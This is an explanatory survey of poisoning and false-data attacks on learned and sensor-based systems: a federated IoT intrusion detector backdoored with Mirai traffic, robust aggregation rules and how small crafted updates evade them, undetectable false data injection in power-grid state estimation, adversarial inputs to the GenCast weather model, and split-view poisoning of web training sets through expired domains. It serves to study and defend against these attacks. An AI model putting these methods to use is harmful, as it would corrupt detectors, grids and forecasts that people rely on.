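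*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) trains a simulated attacker and a detector against each other. The attacker falsifies travel times to make drivers' journeys longer, and the detector is penalized for each false alarm. The resulting detector outperformed the simpler ones in the comparison. However, the model assumes that a single correct alarm stops the attack permanently, whereas a real service would have to fall back on trusted sensors or historical averages, if it had them.

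Privacy protection can make routes even harder to check. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data (2025)*, phones randomly alter their routes before sharing them, so the server never receives the true routes. When 20 percent of users were fake, the score of the travel patterns the attacker wanted to promote rose more than fourfold, and simple defences failed.

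None of these studies documents a real case in which fake phones corrupted a learned traffic forecast, and Eghtesad and colleagues still use Weckert's cart as their example of an attack on crowdsourced navigation. At sea, however, false location data are a confirmed problem. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore (2026)* analysed position reports from more than 367,000 vessels and found regions of GPS spoofing, in which someone transmits false satellite signals that make ships' receivers calculate the wrong position. If someone did this to phones in a city, a co-location graph would offer little protection, because the false reports would come from real phones with long records of meeting other drivers.

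## Home networks: poisoning an intrusion detector trained across IoT gateways

Waze could compare phones' position reports because it received them all on its own servers, but some systems that learn from connected devices never collect the raw data. In *federated learning*, many devices compute updates on their own data, and a server combines the updates into one model. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021). The method also suits home networks, where traffic from cameras and plugs reveals when people are home and what they do there. Keeping that traffic off the server protects their privacy but also prevents the server from checking the data.

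### How DÏoT learns what is normal

Many cheap connected devices have security holes that their makers are slow to patch, so a household may want an intrusion detector, software that watches network traffic for signs of an attack. A detector that looks for the signatures of known attacks misses new ones. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) therefore presents a detector that learns normal traffic patterns and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them.

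In each home, a security gateway that also serves as the Wi-Fi router identifies each device's type and downloads a model for that type. The gateway converts each packet, a small unit of network data, into a symbol that represents seven properties, including direction, length and protocol. The model, a neural network, estimates the probability of each symbol from the 20 before it. The gateway treats a packet as anomalous if its probability is below 1 percent, and raises an alarm when more than half of 250 consecutive packets are anomalous.

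To train the model, each gateway adjusts its copy on local traffic and sends the new parameters to a server. The server computes

G = (s₁/s) × W₁ + (s₂/s) × W₂ + … + (sₙ/s) × Wₙ

where Wᵢ stands for the parameters from gateway i, sᵢ for the number of data samples behind them, and s for the total number of samples. The gateways then download the global model G, and the cycle repeats. A home with 6,000 samples counts twice as much as one with 3,000.

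The researchers tested DÏoT on 33 devices of 23 types. Five of the devices proved vulnerable to Mirai, malware that infects devices through easily guessed default passwords and uses them to flood targets with traffic. DÏoT detected 95.6 percent of the attacks from these five, after 257 milliseconds on average. It raised no false alarms during a week with 14 devices in real homes. It detected infected devices in only a third of cases when they were just waiting for commands, a stage in which they send very little traffic.

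Giving each device type its own model was important for keeping false alarms down. A single model for all devices caught slightly more attacks, 97.2 percent, but would have raised about eight false alarms a day in the same homes. Federated training reduced accuracy only slightly. With the data divided among 15 gateways, detection fell from 95.6 to 94.1 percent and there were still no false alarms.

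These results assume that devices are clean when they leave the factory, so that the gateway has time to learn their legitimate traffic, and that the gateway itself is not compromised. DÏoT also has to cope with firmware updates, which change a device's normal behaviour. If many gateways raise an alarm about the same device type at once, the server can cancel the alarms and relearn the model. A fast malware outbreak would produce much the same pattern of alarms, so the researchers suggest that a human expert confirm the decision.

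An attacker who has taken over a device could poison the detector by feeding it misleading traffic when it retrains. Gateways could filter out suspicious traffic before learning from it, but an owner with physical access to a gateway might remove the filter. The researchers left protection on the server to later work. They thought it would be very hard to disguise malware traffic as normal, because changing a packet's properties tends to spoil the attack.

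### Teaching the detector to accept malware

Three of DÏoT's designers then attacked their own system in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020). The attack changes what the detector counts as normal instead of disguising the malware traffic. A hijacked device mixes malware traffic into its ordinary traffic in amounts too small to set off an alarm. The gateway stores all of it as normal and trains on it. After some rounds of averaging, the global model accepts that malware traffic in every home, including those where the attacker controls nothing. The researchers call this a backdoor, and its trigger is the malware traffic itself. The attacker needs only the devices connected to the gateways, so the gateways themselves can remain secure.

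The data came from 46 devices in a smart home and an office, and from devices that the researchers had infected with Mirai. They first measured how much malware traffic a device could send without the detector flagging it. Across five device types, the average was about 37 percent of the volume of benign traffic.

They then simulated 100 gateways that monitored a weather station. When 20 of them had poisoned data, with 35 malicious packets for every 100 benign ones, the attack success rate was 100 percent, and the model still accepted all benign traffic. If every gateway contributes the same amount of benign traffic, the poison makes up 6.5 percent of all training data. The success rate fell below 100 percent only when 5 percent of the gateways or fewer were poisoned.

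As with false ratings on an obscure subject, no other training data contradicts the poisoned data. DÏoT learns only from traffic assumed to be normal, so homes without poisoned data supply no examples of Mirai labelled as malicious.

Two kinds of defence failed to reliably stop the attack. The first sorts the gateways' models into two clusters by distance and discards the smaller cluster. With 25 of 100 gateways poisoned, it caught the attack at 30 malicious packets per 100 benign ones but missed it at 20 per 100, where the attack reached 100 percent success after three rounds. The second shrinks large updates and adds random noise to the average. At 20 per 100, the attack still succeeded completely after four rounds, and the strongest noise made the detector reject 5.8 percent of benign traffic. By comparison, the single-model version of DÏoT had a false alarm rate of 0.67 percent, which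 its designers already considered too high to be practical.

Nguyen and colleagues used clustering to represent a family of published defences and did not run each one, so their test does not show that every defence in the family would fail. The simulated homes shared one dataset for each device type, so they probably resembled each other more than real homes do. This should have helped the defence by making poisoned models easier to spot.

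The researchers suggest better filtering on the gateways as well as on the server. Recording where sensor data comes from would add little here, because the malicious packets really do come from the weather station.

### Averages that limit a minority

*Robust aggregation* means combining many inputs by a rule that limits what a minority of them can do. Suppose ten gateways each send a proposed change to one parameter. Nine send +0.1 and one sends −5. The plain average is (9 × 0.1 − 5)/10 = −0.41, so a single gateway has reversed the direction of training. Like the broken thermometer, it could move the average without limit, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out. ("Byzantine" is the computer scientists' word for a participant that may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction.)

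The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the proposed changes to each parameter separately. Here it gives +0.1.

The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. The server sorts the values, drops a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. If it drops one value from each end, it removes the −5 and one +0.1, and the remaining eight values average +0.1. But the server has to guess the number of attackers in advance. If two gateways send −5 and it still drops one value from each end, the result is −0.54.

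Krum compares whole updates. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes it as a search for one participant who is probably honest. With n updates and m suspected attackers, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the smallest total. In the example, each update has seven such neighbours. The total is 0 for an honest update and 7 × 5.1², or about 182, for the false one, so Krum picks +0.1. A variant, Multi-Krum, selects several updates and averages them.

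Norm clipping limits the length of every update without trying to identify attackers. The server calculates the length as the square root of the sum of the update's squared changes, and scales down any update that exceeds the limit. With a limit of 0.2, the −5 becomes −0.2 and the average is +0.07, so the attacker still slows training slightly but can no longer reverse it.

Yin and colleagues work out how much damage remains. With m machines holding n examples each, and a share a of the machines under an attacker's control, the error is at least of the order of

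a/√n + 1/√(nm)

for a class of well-behaved training problems, and the trimmed mean achieves this. As in Kamath's formula for the median, recruiting more participants shrinks only the second term. Here, though, more data on each machine also shrinks the first, because a machine that has averaged many examples of its own varies less from its neighbours, which leaves an attacker less room.

The bound does not include the model's size. Under weaker assumptions about the data, the trimmed mean shares the median's weakness in models with many parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). Yin's analysis also assumes all machines draw their data from the same source, which is doubtful for homes.

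### When honest homes disagree

In the example, the honest gateways agreed exactly. Suppose instead that nine honest homes send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which again average +0.1, and that the attacker sends −0.3. Nothing distinguishes his update from an honest home's. The server drops one value from each end, and the other eight average +0.05, so he has halved the step. If he had sent −5, the trimmed mean would still have been +0.05. The rule therefore caps the damage, but the cap depends on how much honest homes differ. He can also push in the same direction every round.

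Baruch and colleagues showed that this works on real models. They made small changes to many parameters, all within the natural spread of honest updates, and defeated Krum, the trimmed mean and a combination of the two. With 20 percent of participants corrupt, they cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent. They also planted backdoors without hurting accuracy. The honest participants all had similar data, so their updates varied mainly because of the ordinary randomness of training, and that variation was enough to hide the attack. Updates from different households would vary more, which would let an attacker make larger changes undetected.

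The same differences hurt honest participants. If the gateway that sent −5 belongs to a family who use their camera in an unusual but harmless way, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum will ignore its update as they would an attacker's. The global model then never learns that family's traffic and may keep raising false alarms in their home.

Shejwalkar and colleagues compare how several aggregation rules affect accuracy on an image-recognition task with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6 percent accuracy, and the median reached 84.2. Krum reached only 46.9, presumably because it keeps one participant's update in each round and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, reached 86.2.

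Theory suggests that no rule can fully remove the difficulty. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) states that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless there is a limit to how much honest participants differ, since otherwise an attacker's false data could pass for an unusual participant's real data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) found that existing rules can fail to settle on a good model when participants' data differ, even if nobody attacks.

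Bucketing, the remedy in that paper's title, puts updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual updates. But one attacker is enough to corrupt a group's average. If ten gateways form five pairs, three attackers, or 30 percent of the gateways, can corrupt three of the five averages, a majority. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that such preliminary steps add computation and can lower the breakdown point.

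DÏoT's separate models help here too. Two weather stations of the same make behave more alike than a weather station and a camera, so an attacker has less variation to hide in. However, fewer homes contribute to each model.

### How many homes an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most of this research assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Earlier papers on attacks that degrade a model's overall performance assumed the attacker controlled 20 to 50 percent of participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25 percent would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1 percent of participants for an attacker who can alter only the data on a device, and 0.01 percent for one who breaks into the device and writes false updates directly.

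Their argument is mainly about cost. For Gboard, 0.01 percent is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their figure of about $25 each. Reverse-engineering the app and evading its abuse detection would add to that. A criminal with that many phones could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud.

They then tested plain averaging at these shares on three standard tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of participants alter data | 0.01% send false updates |
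|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers call plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, but that is an overstatement, since one participant in 10,000 reduced its accuracy on handwriting by ten points. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping or another robust rule, attacks by even 1 percent of participants reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute also worked well against altered data. In DÏoT this would mean capping sᵢ, much as a rating service might cap the number of ratings it accepts per account.

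The objection is weaker for home networks. In the slides for their 2020 talk, *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues count more than 145,000 devices infected with Mirai. The attackers didn't have to buy these devices, and a camera with a default password lacks the protections that make phones expensive to hijack. Someone attacking DÏoT also needs only to alter data, which is the easier of the two tasks that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe.

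Separate models increase the attacker's share further, because malware tends to spread through particular products. If 10,000 participating homes own the same camera and a flaw in it lets the attacker infect 2,000 of them, those homes make up 20 percent of the contributors to that camera's model, even if they are a much smaller share of all participating homes.

However, homes with such a detector should be harder to infect than most. DÏoT detected Mirai after 223 packets, while the malware was still preparing the device for installation. The attacker would need devices that were infected before the gateway arrived, malware that the detector misses at first, or his own devices connected to many gateways. The success rate also fell when he reached 5 percent of the gateways or fewer, so the attack as tested might achieve little at 0.1 percent.

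Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their results for general degradation do not rule them out. They also assume that the service keeps out Sybil identities. A provider that let anyone register any number of gateways would lose that protection, as happened with the fake cars on Waze. Their estimate seems the better guide for a well-run service with millions of varied participants. For a detector with a few thousand homes per device type, an attacker share of several percent is plausible, and the experiments so far provide little evidence about backdoors at shares between 0.1 and 5 percent.

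### Recent tests, and datasets that are too easy

Studies of poisoned intrusion detectors still test attackers who control a large share of devices. *FedMADE* (2024) altered the labels on up to 40 percent of devices, though it acknowledges that smaller shares are more practical. With 35 percent of devices compromised, a detector trained by plain averaging still classified 94 percent of attack traffic correctly but only 23 percent of benign traffic. An owner would soon notice the almost constant alarms from such a detector, but would not soon notice that a detector had learned to accept Mirai traffic.

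In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) poisoned four kinds of classifier on three public datasets. Each classifier was trained in one place on labelled examples of attacks. Flipping labels did the most harm, cutting accuracy by up to 40 percent. Logistic regression (a simple linear method) and neural networks were affected most, while methods that combine many decision trees held up better. The paper gives no poison rate, so its results do not show how much corruption a detector can tolerate.

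The study shows that testing only on easier datasets can hide the harm an attack does. On clean data from Edge-IIoTset, a collection of industrial traffic, three of the classifiers scored near or above 99 percent, which the researchers attribute partly to the dataset's clear class structure. On N-BaIoT, which records devices infected with two botnets, the best classifier reached 99.96 percent. The researchers then altered malicious examples to resemble benign traffic. This barely changed the results on those two datasets but sharply reduced the scores of logistic regression and neural networks on CICIoT2023, a collection with 33 types of attack.

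Overall accuracy can also mislead. On clean CICIoT2023 data, one tree-based method had an accuracy of 99.3 percent but an F1 score of only 74.2 percent. The F1 score balances missed attacks against false alarms. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) trained a detector for water systems with seven honest participants and three malicious ones. Normal operation made up 88 percent of the test record, so a detector could fail badly during a short attack with little effect on its overall score. The study therefore measured detection only during the targeted attacks.

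*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) repeated comparisons of defences against backdoors after removing common flaws in how researchers test them, for instance by keeping the server's trusted data separate from the participants' data. When participants differed strongly, a defence called RepGuard, which compares the models' internal representations of data, held the attack success rate to 48 percent. The rate was 86 percent with FLTrust, an older method that gives more weight to updates resembling the server's own. RepGuard's advantage disappeared when the attacker used a strong trigger, meaning one that changed the traffic more. With a weak trigger, 10 percent of attacks succeeded against RepGuard, but with strong triggers about 95 percent succeeded whatever the defence. The results for strong triggers matter more because the attacker chooses the trigger.

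Privacy creates a further problem, because all the robust rules require the server to read individual updates, which can reveal something about the data behind them. Some systems therefore use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the combined result. The server then cannot sort the updates, measure their lengths or find their neighbours. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) tried to combine the two kinds of protection in a detector for oilfield networks. Backdoors passed its filter, and when 30 percent of participants were malicious, it was less robust than Multi-Krum working on unencrypted updates.

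## Power-grid and weather sensors: false readings that agree with one another

The poisoned gateways changed what an intrusion detector had learned, whereas falsifying the readings of a power grid or weather network is usually run-time manipulation. Physical laws link the quantities that different sensors in these networks measure, so one false reading will usually contradict others, a protection that a traffic map lacks on an empty road. To go unnoticed, an attacker has to falsify several readings so that they agree with one another.

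Software checks a grid's meter readings with fixed equations rather than a learned model, so we can work out exactly which false readings will pass.

### How grid operators check their meters

Meters at substations and elsewhere measure quantities such as the power flowing along a line and the power entering or leaving the network at a *bus*, a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. A control centre uses these readings to estimate the *state* of the grid. In the simplest model, the state consists of the voltage angle at each bus, because differences between these angles drive the flow of power. Operators use the estimate to predict what would happen if, say, a generator broke down, and may raise another generator's output as a precaution.

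The standard linear model is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x the unknown state, e the meters' random errors, and H a table of numbers that follows from the layout of the network. There are more readings than unknowns. The software looks for the state x̂ that comes closest to explaining all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. The part it cannot explain, z − Hx̂, is the *residual*. If the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept.

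Suppose three sensors measure x1, x2 and the difference x1 − x2, and report 5, 3 and 2. An attacker changes the first reading to 7. The readings no longer agree, because 7 − 3 is 4, not 2. The best fit is x1 = 6.33 and x2 = 3.67, which misses each reading by 0.67 and leaves a residual of length 1.15. If the sensors' errors are typically 0.1, a threshold of about 0.2 gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, so the software easily detects the change. But the residual doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because the fit misses all three readings by the same amount.

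If the attacker reports 7, 3 and 4 instead, the state x1 = 7, x2 = 3 fits all three readings exactly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate of x1 is wrong by 2.

### Why no threshold helps

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works on any grid that fits the linear model. The attacker chooses an error c that he wants to introduce into the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The software's estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

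(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. In the example, c is (2, 0) and Hc is (2, 0, 2). Changes of this form are also the only ones that leave the residual exactly as it was. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the false readings are just what honest meters would report if the grid really were in the other state. Kamath's limit on robust estimates has a similar cause.

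The attacker in the toy case had to alter two of the three sensors, but in a large grid he needs to alter a far smaller share. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. To set one state variable to a value of their choice, they usually had to alter only 10 meters, or 0.9 percent. A median, which worked for the city's thermometers, would not help because each grid meter measures something different and only a few depend on any one bus.

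This also means the attacker can work locally. *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes how an attacker can falsify the state of chosen buses by altering only the meters in one part of the network. To the operator, some electricity demand then appears to move from one bus to another while the total stays the same, so comparing total generation with total demand would not expose the attack.

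An attacker who cannot reach enough meters can still exploit the software's tolerance for ordinary errors. In the toy case, raising only the first reading by 0.3 leaves a residual of about 0.17, below the threshold, and shifts the estimate of x1 by 0.2. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. The damage it can do is limited, but an attacker who combines it with a consistent change can do more damage than with either alone.

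Real grids do not follow the linear model exactly, and Liu and colleagues warned that attacks built on it might have limited effect on large grids. But according to *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks* (2017), an attacker can also defeat the check in the more accurate nonlinear model by reporting the readings that its equations give for the false state. To do this, he needs an estimate of the grid's present state, because the same error c changes the readings by different amounts depending on that state.

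The practical obstacles are greater. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which normally only the control centre knows and which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns. The attacker also has to tamper with meters at guarded substations or alter their data before the software uses it. Experienced operators may notice something odd even if the software detects nothing. All the results above come from equations and simulations, so they show that the residual test can be evaded but not how often an attacker could evade it.

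### Securing enough meters

The obvious defense is to secure some of the meters so well that nobody can falsify them. In the toy case, securing any two of the three sensors is enough. If the operator secures only the first, the attacker can still report 5, 4 and 1. If the operator also secures the third, x1 must be 5 and the difference must be 2, so x2 can only be 3.

In general, an attacker cannot create a consistent set of false readings if the secured meters alone are enough to work out the grid's whole state. That requires at least as many secured meters as there are state variables. The 300-bus grid has 299 voltage angles to estimate (engineers fix one as a reference), so the operator would have to secure at least 299 of the 1,122 meters, or more than a quarter, to rule out an attack that usually needs 10. The operator needs so many more meters than the attacker because it has to protect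 every place the attacker might choose.

Securing a meter also means protecting its data all the way to the control centre. The grid's layout changes, so 299 meters that determine its state today may not do so when a line is out of service, and the operator would need to secure extra ones. Adding ordinary, unsecured meters instead makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it. With a fourth sensor for x1 + x2, the attacker would report 7, 3, 4 and 10, which still agree with one another.

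Partial protection still has some value. Securing only the first sensor in the toy case leaves x2 exposed but keeps any undetected change to x1 small. An operator who cannot afford to secure 299 meters could begin with those that protect the buses where a false estimate would do the most harm.

### From weather observations to a forecast

Weather services also combine readings from many sensors into one estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere. A forecasting model starts from this estimate. Until recently that model was always a simulation based on the laws of physics, but newer models learn from past weather instead.

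*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes how weather observations are collected and checked. They come from weather stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites, with satellites supplying about 90 percent of the data. Quality control uses hand-written rules to check whether each observation fits with nearby and earlier ones, and whether it falls within a reasonable range of the best available estimate. A thermometer that reads a degree too high would probably pass these checks.

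*Data assimilation* then turns the accepted observations into values on a regular grid of points around the globe. For each point, it combines the observations with a short-term forecast made from earlier data, giving more weight to whichever usually has smaller errors. If the forecast for a point is 18 degrees, a thermometer there reads 20 and the two are equally reliable, the result is 19. To raise that result by one degree, an attacker would have to raise the reading by two, or by more if other instruments observe the same place.

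Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, a Google forecasting model that had outperformed the best traditional system for forecasts of up to about two weeks. GenCast takes the two latest states of the weather grid and predicts the state 12 hours later. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a weather map remains, then uses that map to predict the next one. Because the noise is random, each run gives a somewhat different forecast, and comparing several runs shows how uncertain the outcome is.

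### Changing GenCast's forecasts

The attack works backwards from a desired forecast, such as a storm over London. It calculates how a slight change in each input value would affect the forecast, then adjusts all the values together to bring the forecast closer to the desired one. A single state of the weather grid contains more than 5 million values at 65,160 points, so changes too small to matter individually can add up.

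The researchers chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and, for each, a random time in 2022. They altered the grid two days before the target time. They called a forecast extreme if it departed from the normal value for the place and season by more than a threshold based on the top 1 percent of past yearly maximum deviations. The averages were as follows:

| Forecast quantity | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Change at the largest noise allowed (0.25%) |
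|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, averaged over 12 hours | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain and snow in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The middle forecast of five runs had a wind of 30.7 metres per second (111 km/h), which is close to hurricane strength. Taking the median gave no protection because all five runs started from the same altered grid.

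Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real disasters by altering the grid two and a half days before the peak. GenCast had correctly predicted the heavy rain that Cyclone Amphan brought to South Asia in 2020. After the attack, it predicted that the storm would drop its rain at sea and weaken before reaching land, which a forecaster might well believe. The predicted path of Hurricane Katrina (2005) no longer led to New Orleans. The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave went too far, producing predictions of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea that a forecaster would surely have questioned. The three cases were hand-picked, so they do not show how often hiding a disaster would succeed.

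### What "0.1 percent of the measurements" means

The percentages in the paper's experiments measure how much noise the attack adds, relative to the typical error of the short-term forecasts used in data assimilation. The attack may alter values across the entire grid in these experiments, although it changes less than 0.1 percent of the measurements according to the paper's summary. Because the percentages don't count falsified sensors, they aren't comparable with a poison rate.

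Imgrund and colleagues used a rough calculation to relate this noise to what a real attacker could do. About 100 weather satellites contribute data to the system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), so an average satellite accounts for more than 1 percent of the total observation error. They limited the attacker's noise to 0.25 percent of an error that is usually smaller than this total, and concluded that someone who controlled one satellite could add at least that much.

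That conclusion does not follow, because the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. On the power grid, an attacker needs changes of the form Hc and access to the meters that produce them. To corrupt a weather forecast, he needs a particular pattern of changes in temperature, wind and other quantities at thousands of points. He has to produce that pattern through his satellite's observations, which data assimilation mixes with everyone else's. The experiments skipped this step by altering the finished weather grid, which bypassed quality control and data assimilation.

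The researchers acknowledge the gap but argue that their noise limit was conservative and that, with newer models that take in raw observations directly, an attacker could calculate the changes for each observation. Their prediction about newer models may prove right, but they attacked a different system.

Imgrund and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the model's parameters. This is realistic for GenCast and many other weather models, because their developers publish them. Without the parameters, he would have to learn by trial and error, and 1,000 attempts at one forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days. Even with them, he would have to know or closely predict the grid values he is about to alter, early enough to calculate the changes before the forecast runs. And since services keep issuing new forecasts, he may have to continue the attack until someone acts on a false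 one. Imgrund and colleagues think that such an attack would suit a state better than an ordinary criminal, and a state that operates weather satellites could falsify their data without breaking into anything.

### Would anyone notice?

Imgrund and colleagues tested the altered grids for excess noise to see whether a better check could expose the attack. They assumed that the defender knows exactly how much noise to expect, which is an unrealistic advantage. At the noise levels needed for an extreme forecast, the test still detected only about 3 percent of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2 percent of those on rain and snow. It caught two older attack methods over 95 percent of the time in most cases, because they needed much more noise.

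The researchers' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that statistical detection is not viable. Their test adds up the noise but ignores where it is. They did not try a test that checks whether pressure, wind and temperature at neighbouring points are consistent with one another. Such a test might still detect a pattern designed to shift a storm in the forecast, just as a meter reading of 7 looks wrong only when compared with the 3 and the 2. An attacker who knew about the test could try to satisfy it too, but each added condition would leave fewer patterns to choose from.

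A weather service could also compare the learned model's forecast with one from a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues consider doing this whenever the learned model predicts extreme weather, but these checks would miss a cyclone hidden by false readings, because the learned model wouldn't predict extreme weather. Comparing every forecast would remove this weakness, but the service would have to run the slower physics-based model every time. Forecasters would still have to decide which model to believe when the two disagree, and learned models have sometimes been the first to predict a real extreme event correctly.

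The comparison also assumes that the false data affects the two models differently, though both may start from the same altered grid. A physics-based model might well be unaffected, because the attack tailors its changes to GenCast, but the study tested only GenCast.

Training the model on attacked examples, which has helped in other fields, would probably be very expensive at this scale. The other option the researchers discuss is to use only trusted data sources, much as a grid operator would secure its meters. This reduces accuracy, because excluding a foreign satellite leaves parts of the atmosphere less well observed. They recommend postponing large-scale use of learned weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted.

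Weather services already use learned models. ECMWF began running its own, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, and the US agency NOAA introduced learned global models in December 2025. Both still run physics-based models alongside them and use conventional data assimilation to prepare the starting grid. Forecasters could therefore compare a false forecast from a learned model with a physics-based one, and the observations behind it would first have to pass the checks that the experiments skipped. These protections would weaken if a service retired its physics-based model or fed raw observations directly into a learned one.

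### People who tampered with sensors for money

No one has publicly documented an attack like the one on GenCast outside a laboratory. But people have falsified public weather instruments in much simpler ways when a payment depended on the reading.

Two farmers in Colorado pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme to tamper with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). Federally funded crop insurance paid out when less rain than usual fell, so they made the gauges record too little rain. They covered some gauges with farm equipment, and one farmer also cut wires and filled gauges with silicone. Some of the gauges belonged to NOAA. The farmers received prison sentences of two and six months and agreed to pay more than $6.5 million in restitution and civil settlements.

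A more recent case, in Paris, involves suspected tampering. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by four to five degrees. The betting site Polymarket used this station to settle bets on the city's highest temperature of the day. On April 15 the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, as The Straits Times reported in *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, and one trader made more than $21,000. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering with the airport police. Enthusiasts on a weather forum suggested that someone had heated the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the cause, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after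 Polymarket bets*.

Humidity at the station fell abruptly at about the same time. This is consistent with the use of a hairdryer, because warming air by five degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. Heating the instruments would therefore have produced two false readings that agreed with each other, without any need for calculation. Agreement with other stations is much harder to fake. Gazzetta.gr's *Γαλλία* reports a claim by the analytics company Bubblemaps that no other station in the Paris area recorded a similar rise. If so, a comparison with one neighbouring station would have exposed the jump, and quality control at a forecasting centre would probably have rejected it.

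Polymarket settled the bets without such a comparison. Traders and independent meteorologists noticed the odd readings, but Kennedy and colleagues report that gamblers were paid on both days. Polymarket then switched to the station at Le Bourget airport, which left the bets still dependent on a single sensor site. Settling them on the median of three stations would force a cheat to heat two at once. The crop insurance scheme would have been harder to detect from a single day's data, since a storm can soak one farm and miss the next. But a gauge that stayed dry for months while nearby gauges collected rain would stand out.

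The incentive to tamper is growing. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, cites a company press release saying that annual trading in climate and weather bets on Kalshi, another betting site, grew by 500 percent in a year and is on course to reach $1.1 billion. A bet that depends on one instrument pays out on what that instrument records, and people have more control over a thermometer than over the weather. The article's headline calls certain of these markets nearly impossible to trade on with inside information, but only on the grounds that people have little control over the weather.

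## From a web page to a training set: what it costs and what gets through

A false document on the web has to pass through several steps before a model learns from it, whereas a false thermometer reading goes straight to the weather service. First, a program has to copy the page while the false text is there. The text must then survive the *curation pipeline*, which extracts, deduplicates and filters the text of crawled pages to produce a training set.

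### Buying old web addresses

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already put examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get them there. It starts with collections of captioned images, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words. One of these, LAION-5B, covers five billion images, or several hundred terabytes. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, the maintainers of such datasets usually publish only a list of captions and web addresses. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original sites.

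The images in a dataset can change even though its list of addresses and captions is fixed. A site's owner rents its domain name, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. The attacker cannot change the caption, which is part of the list. This attack is called split-view poisoning because later users receive a different picture from the one the dataset's maintainer saw.

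In 2022 they looked up every domain name in ten datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. They then worked out how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. These are their results for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
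| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of the cheapest expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

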